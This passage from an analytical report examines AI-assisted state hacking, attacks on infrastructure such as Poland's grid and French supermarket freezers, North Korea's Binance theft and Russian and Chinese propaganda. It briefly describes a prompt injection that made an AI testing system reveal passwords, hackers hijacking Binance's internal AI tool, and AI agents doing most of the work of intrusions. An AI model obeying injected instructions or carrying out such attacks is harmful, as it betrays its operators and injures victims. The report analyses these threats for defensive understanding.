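Anthropic can see what its customers asked Claude to do and what Claude did. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts from Vapor Panda's controller, which the hackers had sometimes left exposed. Records like these are good evidence of what AI did in an attack.

These cases are weaker evidence of uplift, because nobody has watched the same hackers attack the same targets without AI. The closest to a before-and-after comparison is Vapor Panda, which has been active since 2021 and whose list of targets grew when it started using Artex. CrowdStrike thinks the group wanted more access in less time rather than a new mission (Cornelißen, 2026, *ARTEX*). But the group's orders or staff could also have changed. Comparisons will get harder if all hacking groups use AI in some way, as John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's team, already assumes (ITPro, *We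 can assume that all threat actors are using AI*).

Each company also sees only some of the misuse. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable ones it found, and it cannot see what hackers do with a private copy of DeepSeek. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks using AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, before the month was over, though some of the increase may be because it looked harder.

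These companies also have a commercial interest in their findings. Google presented its November findings in *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) together with its own product for defending against such attacks. The findings may still be true, but this is a reason to want independent confirmation. For Vapor Panda, Bot Mutiny found no confirmation cited from any government or victim.

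The reports contain even less information about damage. They give numbers of organisations and files, which don't show whether an intruder in a foreign ministry learned a negotiating position or nothing of use. None of the three state campaigns is known to have stopped a government from working. On the scale of harm to democracies, the campaigns fall between nuisance and costly, unless the states later use their access to disrupt something.

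### Can a small group now match a state?

Anthropic argues that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. The press put it more strongly, as in Otto's (2026) headline, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

Three cases from Anthropic support this. A French-speaking activist used stolen access to AI models to break into systems used by European political parties and media, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Criminals linked to a group called ShinyHunters collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. A team in the Chinese city of Changsha, including at least two undergraduates, had agents examine network equipment around the clock and found more than a dozen possible zero-days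 in a month.

Guru and colleagues offer some statistical support. Among their 832 accounts, the user's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. The measure is rough, though, because Claude graded the users' skill from their requests.

The claim holds for the number of victims and the speed of the theft, but not for much else that a state brings to an attack. When Vapor Panda broke into a Greek government body, its operator gave the agent a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory, including keys that probably nobody had changed since, and another key from a 2024 leak. A newcomer with the same software would not have had them. The Russian hackers broke into hotel suppliers to reach particular guests, and they worked for a country that could use stolen drone designs in a war. States can also wait for years and protect their hackers from arrest. The Changsha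 team scanned foreign governments but concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims inside China.

States have the same AI agents as everyone else, and more skilled people to direct them. A lone hacker in 2026 may be able to do what took a team in 2024, but state teams have become more capable too. The more troubling effect for democracies may be that attacks are harder to attribute. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of a state, but Anthropic says this signal is no longer reliable. A government that cannot tell whether an attack came from a student or an intelligence service will find it harder to respond to either.

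### New kinds of attack

Meyers said the agents he tracks are doing nothing new, "just doing it at a speed and scale that we're unaccustomed to". That is true of most of the cases above. Malware that writes new code while it runs and attacks on AI systems themselves may be exceptions. In one such attack, a Russian-speaking criminal hid instructions in material that an AI company's testing system would process, and the system revealed its passwords. The criminal then ran further attacks at the company's expense. States can do this too. ITPro reported that a Chinese-linked group used victims' cloud accounts to host its own model during a campaign against American medical facilities. The method is new, but attackers still use it to steal data and computing power.

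The stronger argument for expecting something new is that the known campaigns used weaker models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Mythos-class models in the period its report covers. Claude Mythos Preview, the model it withheld in April 2026, can find and exploit flaws at a level approaching the most skilled human researchers, according to Guru and colleagues. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but was unsure how much the model added in practice to finding them. On that trend, attackers would have reached the same level of skill anyway, only later. By December, Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, was nevertheless writing of a "major step change", in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*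 (2026).

AI could change state hacking more through cryptography, because a state that defeats an encryption scheme can read messages without entering anyone's network. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found about lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, which would need a quantum computer, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the current American standards. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to keep moving to the newer methods.

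Other discoveries, still unpublished, concern encryption now in use. They led American officials to urge a faster switch away from it, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings. If a hostile state found the same weaknesses, switching would protect only new messages, and the state could still read any old ones it had intercepted and stored.

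## Could AI-assisted attacks shut down essential services?

Investigators have shown AI doing much of the work in some state campaigns, but none of those campaigns shut down an essential service. Spies reading a ministry's email want its computers to keep running, whereas attackers trying to cut off a city's power must at some point interfere with machinery. AI may make such shutdowns more likely, but it helps more with breaking into networks than with disrupting the machinery afterward.

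### From the network to the machinery

Office networks are much alike, so a hacker who has broken into one company knows roughly what to expect at the next. Power stations and waterworks also have a second kind of network, which opens valves, runs pumps and trips breakers. Much of this equipment is decades old and comes from specialised manufacturers, and each site's engineers have set it up in their own way. An intruder who reaches the controls of a water plant may find only a long list of numbered settings, and to do harm he has to work out which one controls the chlorine pump.

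Even then, safety devices may stop the attacker. A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, and a protective relay disconnects a generator before it damages itself. Staff can often run a plant by hand, as the Ukrainian operators did in 2015, and restore wiped computers from backups within days. To cause lasting damage, an attacker usually has to break something that is slow to replace, such as a large power transformer. Factories build these to order, and a new one can take more than a year to arrive.

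Hackers can destroy machinery. In a 2007 test, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by opening and closing its breakers out of step with the grid. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most researchers attribute to the United States and Israel, later broke about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. But the Idaho engineers were attacking their own generator, and Stuxnet took years to develop. In December 2016, Russian hackers reached the grid's controls in Kyiv but cut power to part of the city for only about an hour. Joe Slowik of the security firm Dragos argued in 2019 that they had also tried to disable protective relays, so that equipment would be at risk when engineers restored the power, but failed because of errors in their code.

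### Speed, intensity and control

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer offered a general explanation for such failures in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). He argued that hackers secretly turn someone else's system against its owner. This is much cheaper than bombing a power station, but the hackers depend on a system they did not design and on going unnoticed.

Attackers want speed (how soon they can act), intensity (how much harm they do, and how widely) and control (whether they cause the effects they intended and no others). Improving one usually means giving up some of the other two. A team in a hurry learns less about its target, so it does less damage or causes damage it did not intend. Greater harm takes longer to prepare, which gives defenders more time to find the attackers.

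Maschmeyer drew his evidence from Russian operations against Ukraine. The hackers behind the 2015 blackout had good control, but they took half a year to cause an outage of a few hours. NotPetya did far more harm, but its makers lost control of it, and it spread to companies in Russia. These are only a few cases from one conflict, so the trilemma is better treated as a tendency than a law.

Of the three limits, AI relaxes the one on speed the most, as in the break-ins that Kaspersky investigated. Attackers can also use some of the time they save to increase intensity, for example by preparing attacks on 30 power companies in the months they used to need for three.

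AI helps attackers least with controlling the equipment itself. A model can read the manual of an obscure controller, which reduces the specialists' advantage, but it cannot learn from the manual how a particular 40-year-old turbine will react. Mistakes are also more damaging to these attacks than to espionage. When Claude invented passwords during the Chinese campaign of 2025, the operators lost some time checking them. An agent that opens the wrong breaker may set off an alarm and end the operation. AI will therefore probably make broad, careless attacks easier before precise ones, which is still dangerous if the attacker does not mind being careless.

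### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, according to a report published the next month by Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska. They got into the wind and solar farms through firewalls that accepted logins from the internet without multi-factor authentication, then damaged the devices that grid operators use to monitor and control the sites remotely. The operators lost contact with the farms, but electricity production continued. At the heating plant, the hackers tried to wipe the computers, but security software stopped them.

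If the attack had worked, 500,000 people could have lost power, according to the NCSC's estimate in Constantin. That is a little over 1% of Poland's population. Britain and the European Union blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service. The security company ESET, which analysed the wiping program, linked it instead to Sandworm, a group within the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

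CERT Polska suspected the hackers used a language model to write part of a wiping script they ran at the manufacturing company. If so, the model gave them little help, because a program that overwrites files is short and Russian hackers had written several effective ones before chatbots existed.

Nobody lost power or heat, so the attack was a nuisance. A successful attack would also have been a nuisance if engineers had restored supply within a day. A week without heating in late December would have been much worse, even if it affected only a small part of the country.

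### The refrigeration attacks of autumn 2026

Commercial freezers warm up briefly at intervals to melt the ice on their coils. On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, hackers changed the defrost settings at about 700 French food shops, according to C4's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026). C4 is a crisis centre that brings together France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, and its military and intelligence services. At one supermarket near Bordeaux, a defrost cycle ran for eight hours and the temperature reached about 50°C, according to DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026).

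Food spoiled at large chains, including Carrefour and Leclerc, and at small butchers' shops and a slaughterhouse. At least 15 fires started. C4 linked the same attack to tampering with controllers at several small hydroelectric plants, where the effects were moderate.

*French officials accuse Iran of being behind refrigerator hacks* (Satter and Stargardter, 2026) cites one supermarket owner's estimate that the hacks cost up to tens of millions of euros in total. If the total was €30 million, the average shop lost about €43,000. That loss could ruin a butcher, but the total is only about a thousandth of one percent of the French economy.

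The attack was the first large-scale cyber sabotage on French soil, according to Al-Monitor's *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges* (2026). It took little skill. ANSSI ruled out a sophisticated attack and blamed basic security failings, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Frigos de supermarchés piratés*. DomainTools Investigations described controllers that anyone could reach from the internet, many with the manufacturer's default password. The hackers did not need malware, because the controllers accept commands from anyone who logs in.

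More attacks followed in at least 11 European countries on 1 and 2 November, according to *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026). *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe* (Coker, 2026) reported that the Irish chain SuperValu cleared chilled and frozen food from 13 shops as a precaution, and that freezers warmed up at an Ikea in Belgium. Hackers also tampered with cold storage at three sites of France's national blood service, where a separate monitoring system saved the stock.

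### Iran, Russia or neither?

On 9 November France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Iran had been at war since February, and Western officials had already linked the unit to attacks on American water utilities. C4 published four pieces of evidence:

- The attackers' servers had also scanned industrial equipment made by Schneider Electric, using a technique that Shahid Kaveh had used since at least April.
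- The attackers found their targets with FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected devices that the unit regularly uses.
- A news outlet tied to the unit publicised the attack on 13 October.
- Investigators found traces of Farsi on the attackers' servers.

The shared servers are the strongest evidence of these, because anyone can use FOFA and a rival could plant Farsi text. French intelligence may also have evidence that it did not publish. Iran rejected the charge, according to the headline of Euronews' *Iran rejects France's 'baseless accusations' on fridge cyberattacks* (2026).

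Others suspected Russia. Two pro-Russian hacker groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest Alliance, claimed responsibility in a video on 4 November, but DomainTools Investigations found nothing in it beyond what the press had already reported. The claims soon disappeared from the internet (Kitson, 2026, *Russia denies involvement in cyberattacks on European supermarkets*). One security specialist thought the evidence pointed to hackers backed by the Russian state. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called such accusations ridiculous. Romania's national cybersecurity director did not suspect a state, because the attacks were so simple.

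The French report covers only the October attack. Iran is the most likely culprit in that attack, but someone else could have carried out the November attacks, since newspapers had described the method by then. Default passwords make attribution harder because anyone could carry out an attack that relies on them.

There is no public evidence that the attackers used AI. C4 does not mention it, and Shahid Kaveh already had scripts for scanning and controlling three manufacturers' industrial equipment by June 2024. Amir Preminger of the security company Claroty told Coker that AI lets attackers scan networks quickly, but he was describing a general trend. AI could matter more in the next attack of this kind, because each make of controller needs separate code, and a model could write it for hundreds of obscure makes in the time a programmer needs for a few.

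### Hidden access and a crisis over Taiwan

A state can break into another country's infrastructure years before it wants to disrupt it. In February 2024 American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into American infrastructure, and the NCSC co-signed the warning. The victims included communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and the hackers had kept their access to some of them for at least five years. They mostly used stolen passwords and the victims' own administrative tools, which left little malware to detect. The agencies concluded that the hackers were prepositioning for later disruption, partly because many of the victims had little worth spying on. China denies involvement.

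Officials most often fear an attack during a war over Taiwan, which would give China both a reason to use this access and less reason to hold back. In peacetime, a blackout in Texas would invite retaliation for no clear gain. In a war, American forces would have to cross the Pacific quickly, relying on civilian ports, railways, power and telephone networks. Volt Typhoon had also broken into networks on Guam, which has major American bases. China might succeed without paralysing the United States if it delayed those forces by two weeks, or if Congress hesitated because voters had no running water.

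Hidden access to a company's network tends not to last, because companies replace servers, change passwords and sometimes find the intruder. It is also awkward to use as a threat. China would have to convince the United States that it could cause a blackout, and any proof would help defenders find out how.

AI agents could make prepositioning easier to maintain by checking thousands of footholds, replacing lost ones, and studying each plant's controls. This is a forecast rather than something investigators have seen, since Volt Typhoon built up the access described in the 2024 warning before capable agents existed. Constantin reported that the NCSC considers China the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure and thinks it "highly likely" that China intends to.

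### The NCSC's forecast for 2028

In its November 2026 annual review, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) On the British intelligence scale that NCSC assessments use, "highly likely" means a chance of roughly 80 to 90%. The review gave the same probability to China and Russia routinely using AI in their cyber operations by that date. Earlier in 2026, the agency's head, Richard Horne, said it was "likely", or about 55 to 75%, that attackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to RUSI.

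These forecasts cover the use of AI but not the resulting damage. The ransomware forecast would come true even if criminals used AI-written malware against a single small water company and no customers lost their water supply.

The NCSC's own counts show no surge so far. Each of its reporting years ends on 31 August.

| Year ending | Reports received | Incidents that needed its help | "Nationally significant" incidents | Share of incidents |
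|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 | 21% |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 | 48% |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 | 24% |

The 2024 figures come from the agency's review for that year. For 2025, HSToday's *UK Cyber Threat Landscape 2025* gives the first two numbers, and POST, the British parliament's science office, gives the number of nationally significant incidents. Constantin reported the 2026 figures.

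Nationally significant incidents fell by 61% in a year, to 80, while reports rose by 6%. In 2025 the label "nationally significant" covered the top three of the agency's six categories of severity. The same label was used in 2026, but press accounts of that year's review do not give the criteria behind it, so part of the fall may come from a change in how staff sort incidents. Neither this fall nor the doubling the year before shows how much Britain's safety changed.

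The latest count also ends too early to show much about AI. Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 both appeared in its last five months, and the refrigeration attacks came later still. Software makers are finding far more flaws than before. The Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand in one month, yet experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation, Martin reported. Google's count of zero-days did jump in August, but most attacks do not require zero-days. Horne expects exploitation of older flaws to follow, and warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months.

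### Who gains more from AI, attackers or defenders?

Horne's warning rests on the best argument that attackers have the advantage, which is that AI agents have time to look for every flaw organisations have left unfixed. An attacker needs only one of these flaws to get in, so defenders have to fix them all. A bank can install a fix overnight, but a water company may have to wait for a planned shutdown, and it may never get a fix if the maker of its controllers has gone out of business.

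The NCSC nevertheless believes that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders own the systems, so they can install sensors, define normal behaviour and make changes, while attackers have to work with what they find. Defenders can also run the best models on their own code before anyone attacks it. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, on joint work with the NCSC, lists three uses for AI: strengthening systems in advance, detecting and investigating intrusions, and automating the response. The NCSC added that the advantage "is not a given" and depends on investment and discipline.

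Both sides can be right, because they have different victims in mind. A large software company with good engineers will probably be safer in 2028 than it was in 2024, but a small water utility with no security staff, which may supply a town, will probably be less safe, at least until someone replaces its equipment. After the October attack in France, the number of Danfoss refrigeration controllers exposed to the internet there fell by 71% within days, according to a headline in Coker's magazine. Owners could have acted before the attack, but most waited until afterwards. At the blood service, a second monitoring system that did not depend on the hacked controllers did more good that night than any AI could have.

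A RUSI commentary suggests that if attackers and defenders have similar AI for finding flaws, the advantage will go to whoever is better at the work that still needs people, such as applying niche skills, recruiting insiders and attacking physical equipment. Russia and China have more capacity for this work than any criminal gang. AI might then make ordinary hacking available to everyone, while only a few states would be able to break a power grid.

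### How bad could it get?

The worst documented state attack on a single essential service in a democracy is probably the one on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, in December 2023. Russian hackers, who had been inside its network for months, wiped thousands of its servers and cut off about 24 million subscribers. Most had service again within days, and the company finished restoring it after eight days. On the scale of harm, the attack was costly and close to serious. NotPetya ranks at about the same level, and neither attack required AI.

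The worst plausible case is a coordinated Chinese attack on American power, water, ports and communications during a war over Taiwan, with AI agents attacking hundreds of companies at once. Repair crews and spare parts would run short, and millions of people could go without an essential service for more than a week.

To become severe, the disruption would have to last for months. Attackers could try to destroy many transformers, which would require the precise control that AI improves least, or they could attack repeatedly. Suppose a company needs three days to restore service after each attack. If the attackers need six months to prepare the next one, customers are without service less than 2% of the time. If AI cuts the preparation to a week, that rises to three days in every ten, or 30%. That would count as unreliable supply for months, even if no transformers were damaged.

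After the second or third attack, however, defenders would disconnect the controls from outside networks and send engineers to run plants by hand, which is slow and expensive but keeps most of the supply going. Repeated attacks could cause severe harm only if they outpaced these measures in many places at once, which would most likely happen only alongside a shooting war. Serious harm is therefore a realistic danger in a Taiwan crisis, but severe harm from hacking alone looks unlikely. This estimate is least certain for utilities so automated that they no longer have enough staff who can run the plant by hand.

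## What does North Korea gain from AI-assisted theft?

North Korean hackers want money, so they have little reason to cause blackouts. Theft brings the regime large sums of foreign currency relative to the size of its poor economy. AI helps the hackers deceive people and helps North Korean agents hold jobs abroad under false names. In their largest theft so far, though, the hackers relied on ordinary deception for most of the steps that investigators have been able to explain.

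### How the thefts work

Cryptocurrency consists of entries in a shared public ledger, or blockchain. Anyone who controls the secret key to some coins can sign a transfer, and no bank can reverse it. Exchanges, where customers buy and sell coins, keep some of their holdings in "hot wallets" connected to the internet so that they can pay out quickly. To rob an exchange, hackers need to reach the few people or systems that can sign those payments.

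North Korean hackers usually trick an employee into opening a file, then work their way from the employee's computer to the cryptocurrency wallets. *It's always North Korea* (White, 2026) describes how they hide the stolen coins by sending them through mixers, which pool many people's funds to obscure who owns what, and from one blockchain to another. Brokers, lax exchanges and Chinese-language payment platforms then turn the coins into cash. A group of governments that monitors sanctions found in 2025 that North Korea had also traded directly in military equipment and copper using stablecoins, which are designed to stay worth one dollar, without first converting them to cash.

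AI is most useful at the start of a theft, for writing convincing messages and faking faces. The OECD's incident monitor recorded one case in *North Korean Hackers Use AI-Enhanced Social Engineering to Steal $100K from Zerion* (2026). The hackers used AI-generated messages and impersonations to get employees' credentials. A larger scheme, FaceStealer, took more than $400 million in 18 months, according to Justice Department figures in AiSeek's *U.S. freezes more than $1.2 billion in stolen Binance assets* (2026). The FBI seized more than 900 webcam videos of the scheme's victims.

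It is unclear how much FaceStealer depended on AI. In an earlier North Korean campaign that Kaspersky described in 2025, hackers invited people to fake video calls and played them secret recordings of previous victims, so the faces looked real without AI.

### The Binance theft

Binance is the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. On 3 November 2026 it published its first account of how hackers had robbed it the week before.

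In June an engineer on the Binance team that runs its wallets was looking for a popular AI coding tool. He downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing software, according to Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack*. A person familiar with the case told Reuters that the hackers had advertised their version, so it appeared above the real one in search results (The Korea Times, *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack*, 2026). Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but by then the hackers knew what his job was and who his colleagues were.

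In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes a message from a "project director" at a company that did not exist, followed by several interviews. A supposed human-resources officer shared personal social media posts to build rapport, and a supposed chief executive appeared on a video call. The engineer then downloaded a coding test to his work computer, and Binance's security software did not detect the malware in it.

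On 20 October the hackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the first engineer's new machine and a third engineer's. The first engineer's machine held a token, a stored digital pass that let the hackers run their own software on Binance's servers.

The hackers struck at 20:05 UTC on 29 October. They could send instructions to Binance's own signing service, so they didn't need to steal a secret key. Within four minutes, five hot wallets had sent them 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, and bitcoin and other coins followed. On the Ethereum blockchain, the hackers gave their own program partial control of a wallet whose transactions needed joint approval from several parties. No single key could revoke that control, so Binance had to devise a way to do it while money was still leaving. The last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56.

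The hackers took about $6.3 billion, most of it in about 20 minutes, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*. Part of it was in stablecoins, which their issuers can freeze. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) reports that the hackers swapped $325 million of stablecoins for $285 million of ether, which has no issuer that can freeze it. They accepted the 12% loss to save time. The first freezes came a little over an hour after the theft began.

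By 3 November Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. American prosecutors then got court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the stolen money, according to Greig's *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (2026). Binance did not make its first major recovery, of $28 million, until December, according to The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026).

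### Who did it?

On 31 October, the FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance theft and named a hacking group it calls TraderTraitor, Radcliffe reported in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. Chainalysis and two other companies that trace cryptocurrency had already reached the same conclusion. They recognised the way the hackers funded their wallets and laundered the proceeds, and one of the companies, Elliptic, linked a wallet that received Binance money to an earlier theft from the exchange Bitget, White reported.

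Kim Yo-jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, called the accusation a "grave political provocation", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean leader's sister blasts FBI's crypto theft probe as 'political provocation'* (2026). She suggested looking at who would end up with the coins, since Washington had announced plans to put confiscated cryptocurrency into a national reserve. That plan gives the United States a reason to seize stolen coins, but it isn't evidence that the United States stole them. The wallet links are much stronger evidence of who took the coins, although a careful impostor could copy some of TraderTraitor's habits. The tracing companies also sell their services to governments.

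### What AI did and did not do

In June, AI was only the bait that drew an engineer looking for an AI tool into a trap. The September interviews could have involved a synthetic face or voice, but Binance has not said so, and a person with a webcam and a convincing story could have been enough.

The only confirmed use of AI in the break-in was on 20 October, when the hackers used Binance's own AI tool. The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026) says the tool helped them reach the deployment token, but Binance did not explain how they used it. Companies often give internal AI tools broad access to code and servers, so anyone who hijacks one may get that access too. If the hackers only needed that access, any other program with the same permissions would have worked just as well. If they instead asked the tool to search for credentials and find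 a route to the wallets, AI saved them skilled work.

Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson thought the laundering was probably automated under human supervision rather than run by an AI agent. Its speed had made people suspect AI. Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets, with a new wallet every 25 seconds, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, but a program that follows fixed rules can work that fast. Some of the supervisors may not have been North Korean. Michael Barnhart of the security company DTEX told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen coins to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage.

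AI could still matter by letting the same team pursue more engineers at once, and so make more attempts. Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If those and the successful attack are counted as 58 attempts, the roughly $3.5 billion that nobody froze comes to about $60 million per attempt. At that rate, an attempt is worth making even if it takes a skilled team months, so these thefts were already worthwhile without AI.

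### Remote workers under false names

North Korea also earns money by getting its people hired. A worker borrows, buys or steals a real person's identity and applies for a remote programming job. Once hired, he has the employer send a laptop to a helper in the country where he claims to live. The helper keeps it running, often next to dozens of others, and the worker controls it from abroad. His pay goes through the helper's accounts, and the regime takes most of it.

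An Arizona woman, Christina Chapman, ran one of these "laptop farms". In 2025 a judge sentenced her to more than eight years in prison. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the scheme involved 309 American companies and brought in $17 million.

AI can help North Korean applicants at almost every stage of getting hired. It can write a CV, alter a photograph, and change a face or voice during an interview. In 2024 the security training company KnowBe4 hired a North Korean who had used AI to alter a stock photograph and had passed four video interviews. He began loading malware soon after his work laptop arrived, and the company blocked his access.

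AI can also do the job itself. In August 2025 Anthropic described North Korean workers who apparently could not write code or communicate professionally in English without Claude, yet passed technical interviews and kept their jobs. This is better evidence of uplift than anything in the Binance case. North Korea used to need years to train a programmer who could pass as a foreign professional. If Anthropic read the conversations correctly, the regime can now use people it would once have had to reject.

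North Koreans also seem to be submitting a growing share of job applications. In *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (Sabin, 2026), Vijay Balasubramaniyan, who runs the voice-security company Pindrop, says they submitted one in 343 applications to his customers in 2025 and one in 47 in 2026. The share rose sevenfold, but it measures applications rather than people or hires, and one worker with a chatbot can send hundreds. Pindrop also has a commercial interest in the problem, since it sells products for detecting fakes.

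A United Nations panel estimated in 2024 that North Korea's remote IT workers earned between $250 million and $600 million a year. The hackers who robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 took about $1.5 billion in one day, but wages arrive every month and people rarely try to freeze them.

### How much money is it?

The table compares each year's thefts with North Korea's national income in 2024. North Korea publishes few economic statistics, so the income figure, about 44 trillion won (roughly $32 billion), is an estimate by South Korea's central bank. The first three theft totals come from Chainalysis, as reported by The Record and White, and the last comes from TRM Labs.

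| Year | Cryptocurrency stolen | Compared with a $32 billion income |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.66 billion | 2% |
| 2024 | $1.34 billion | 4% |
| 2025 | About $2 billion | 6% |
| 2026, to 30 October | $7.4 billion | 23% |

Companies that trace cryptocurrency disagree about which thefts to blame on North Korea. Chainalysis counted $6.75 billion stolen through the end of 2025, while TRM Labs counted about $5.4 billion.

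The jump in TRM Labs' total for 2026 comes from one theft of almost $6.4 billion from Binance, the largest exchange in the world. Without it, North Korea would have stolen about $1 billion in ten months, well below its pace in 2025. The table is therefore not good evidence that AI is making theft grow faster and faster, and the yearly totals cannot show whether AI made the Binance theft more likely.

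The regime also cannot spend everything it steals. After the freezes, the 2026 total falls to about $4.5 billion, before launderers take their share. That is still a lot of money for North Korea, whose military spending the U.S. State Department estimated at up to about $4 billion a year in the late 2010s. South Korean defence researchers estimated that the 33 ballistic missiles it fired in the first half of 2022 cost between $400 million and $650 million. Foreign currency is especially scarce, since the country's recorded goods exports were only about $360 million in 2024, though that excludes arms for Russia, which may have earned it billions more.

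### How this harms democracies

The direct losses from the largest theft in the history of cryptocurrency were easy to absorb, and the theft was only a nuisance for any one democracy. Binance had to stop deposits and withdrawals for several days, but it promised to cover every customer's losses and said within a week that it had replaced 98% of the affected assets. When withdrawals resumed on 1 November, customers took out a net $3.64 billion in less than ten hours, about 2% of what the exchange held. The theft did not leave any government unable to pay its staff or force any hospital to close.

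North Korea has done more damage to essential services with ransomware than with theft. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, locked hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts and led to thousands of cancelled appointments. WannaCry earned its makers very little, so it is a poor model for a state that wants money, but a careless attempt at extortion can do more public harm than a theft of billions.

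Remote workers pose a different danger because they already have a password and a reason to be inside the network. In a 2025 case, the U.S. Department of Justice said people in such a scheme gained access to export-controlled data at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. One worker in the right company could be worth far more to the regime than his salary. He could also leave a hidden way back into the network for later sabotage, though the known cases mostly involve wages, stolen data and extortion.

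The most serious harm comes from the weapons the money buys. American officials said in 2023 that cybercrime paid for about half of North Korea's missile programme, according to White. Outsiders can't check that figure, and stopping the thefts wouldn't necessarily halve the programme, because the regime could take money from elsewhere in its budget. It did so before it stole cryptocurrency on a large scale, and it tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Theft probably lets it build more weapons, and sooner, while spending less of its other income on them.

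AI accounts for only part of what North Korea's hackers steal, so it contributes less to the missile programme than theft as a whole does. Suppose theft funds half of the programme and AI accounts for a fifth of the stolen money, a figure invented for this example. The money stolen because of AI would then fund a tenth of the programme. That could matter if it bought components North Korea cannot make itself. The thefts alone are nowhere near severe, but a larger arsenal would give North Korea more power to threaten South Korea, Japan or the United States over their defence policies.

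## How do Russia and China use AI for propaganda?

AI has made it much cheaper for Russia and China to plan influence operations, write the material and create fake personas to post it. It has helped much less with winning an audience, which is hard because most people already have plenty to read. Propaganda is useless unless people see it, and the operations with the widest reach have mostly relied on popular accounts, real news outlets and politicians.

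### From plan to post

Operators first decide whom to reach, with what story and on which platforms. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead anyway. A Russian user had ChatGPT edit proposals for covert campaigns in Africa that included local agents and large public events. The most ambitious had a budget of up to $600,000 a year.

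AI helps most with producing content. A Russian speaker can turn one prompt into a batch of comments in English or Spanish without hiring anyone who knows the language. Operators also use AI to hide where the text came from. Some told ChatGPT to remove signs that the writer was Russian, and others asked it to avoid long dashes, which many readers see as a sign of AI writing. In one article on a Ghanaian news site, someone had deleted the dashes and left the sentences garbled.

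The operators then need people who seem to hold these opinions. Chinese operators had ChatGPT write as immigrants, students, mothers and clerks living in the United States, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). AI can give each persona a biography, a face and a way of talking, but operators do not always need AI to create one. "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from Bergen, was credited with more than 50 articles, some written with ChatGPT. His photograph also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

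The last stage is finding out what worked. AI can collect and summarise reactions, and one Chinese team planned to keep testing topics, formats and audiences on Facebook. But views and shares don't show whether anyone changed their mind. Staff also have a reason to impress their managers, and several operators used ChatGPT to write or polish their progress reports, so a good report doesn't necessarily mean the operation worked.

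### The audience problem

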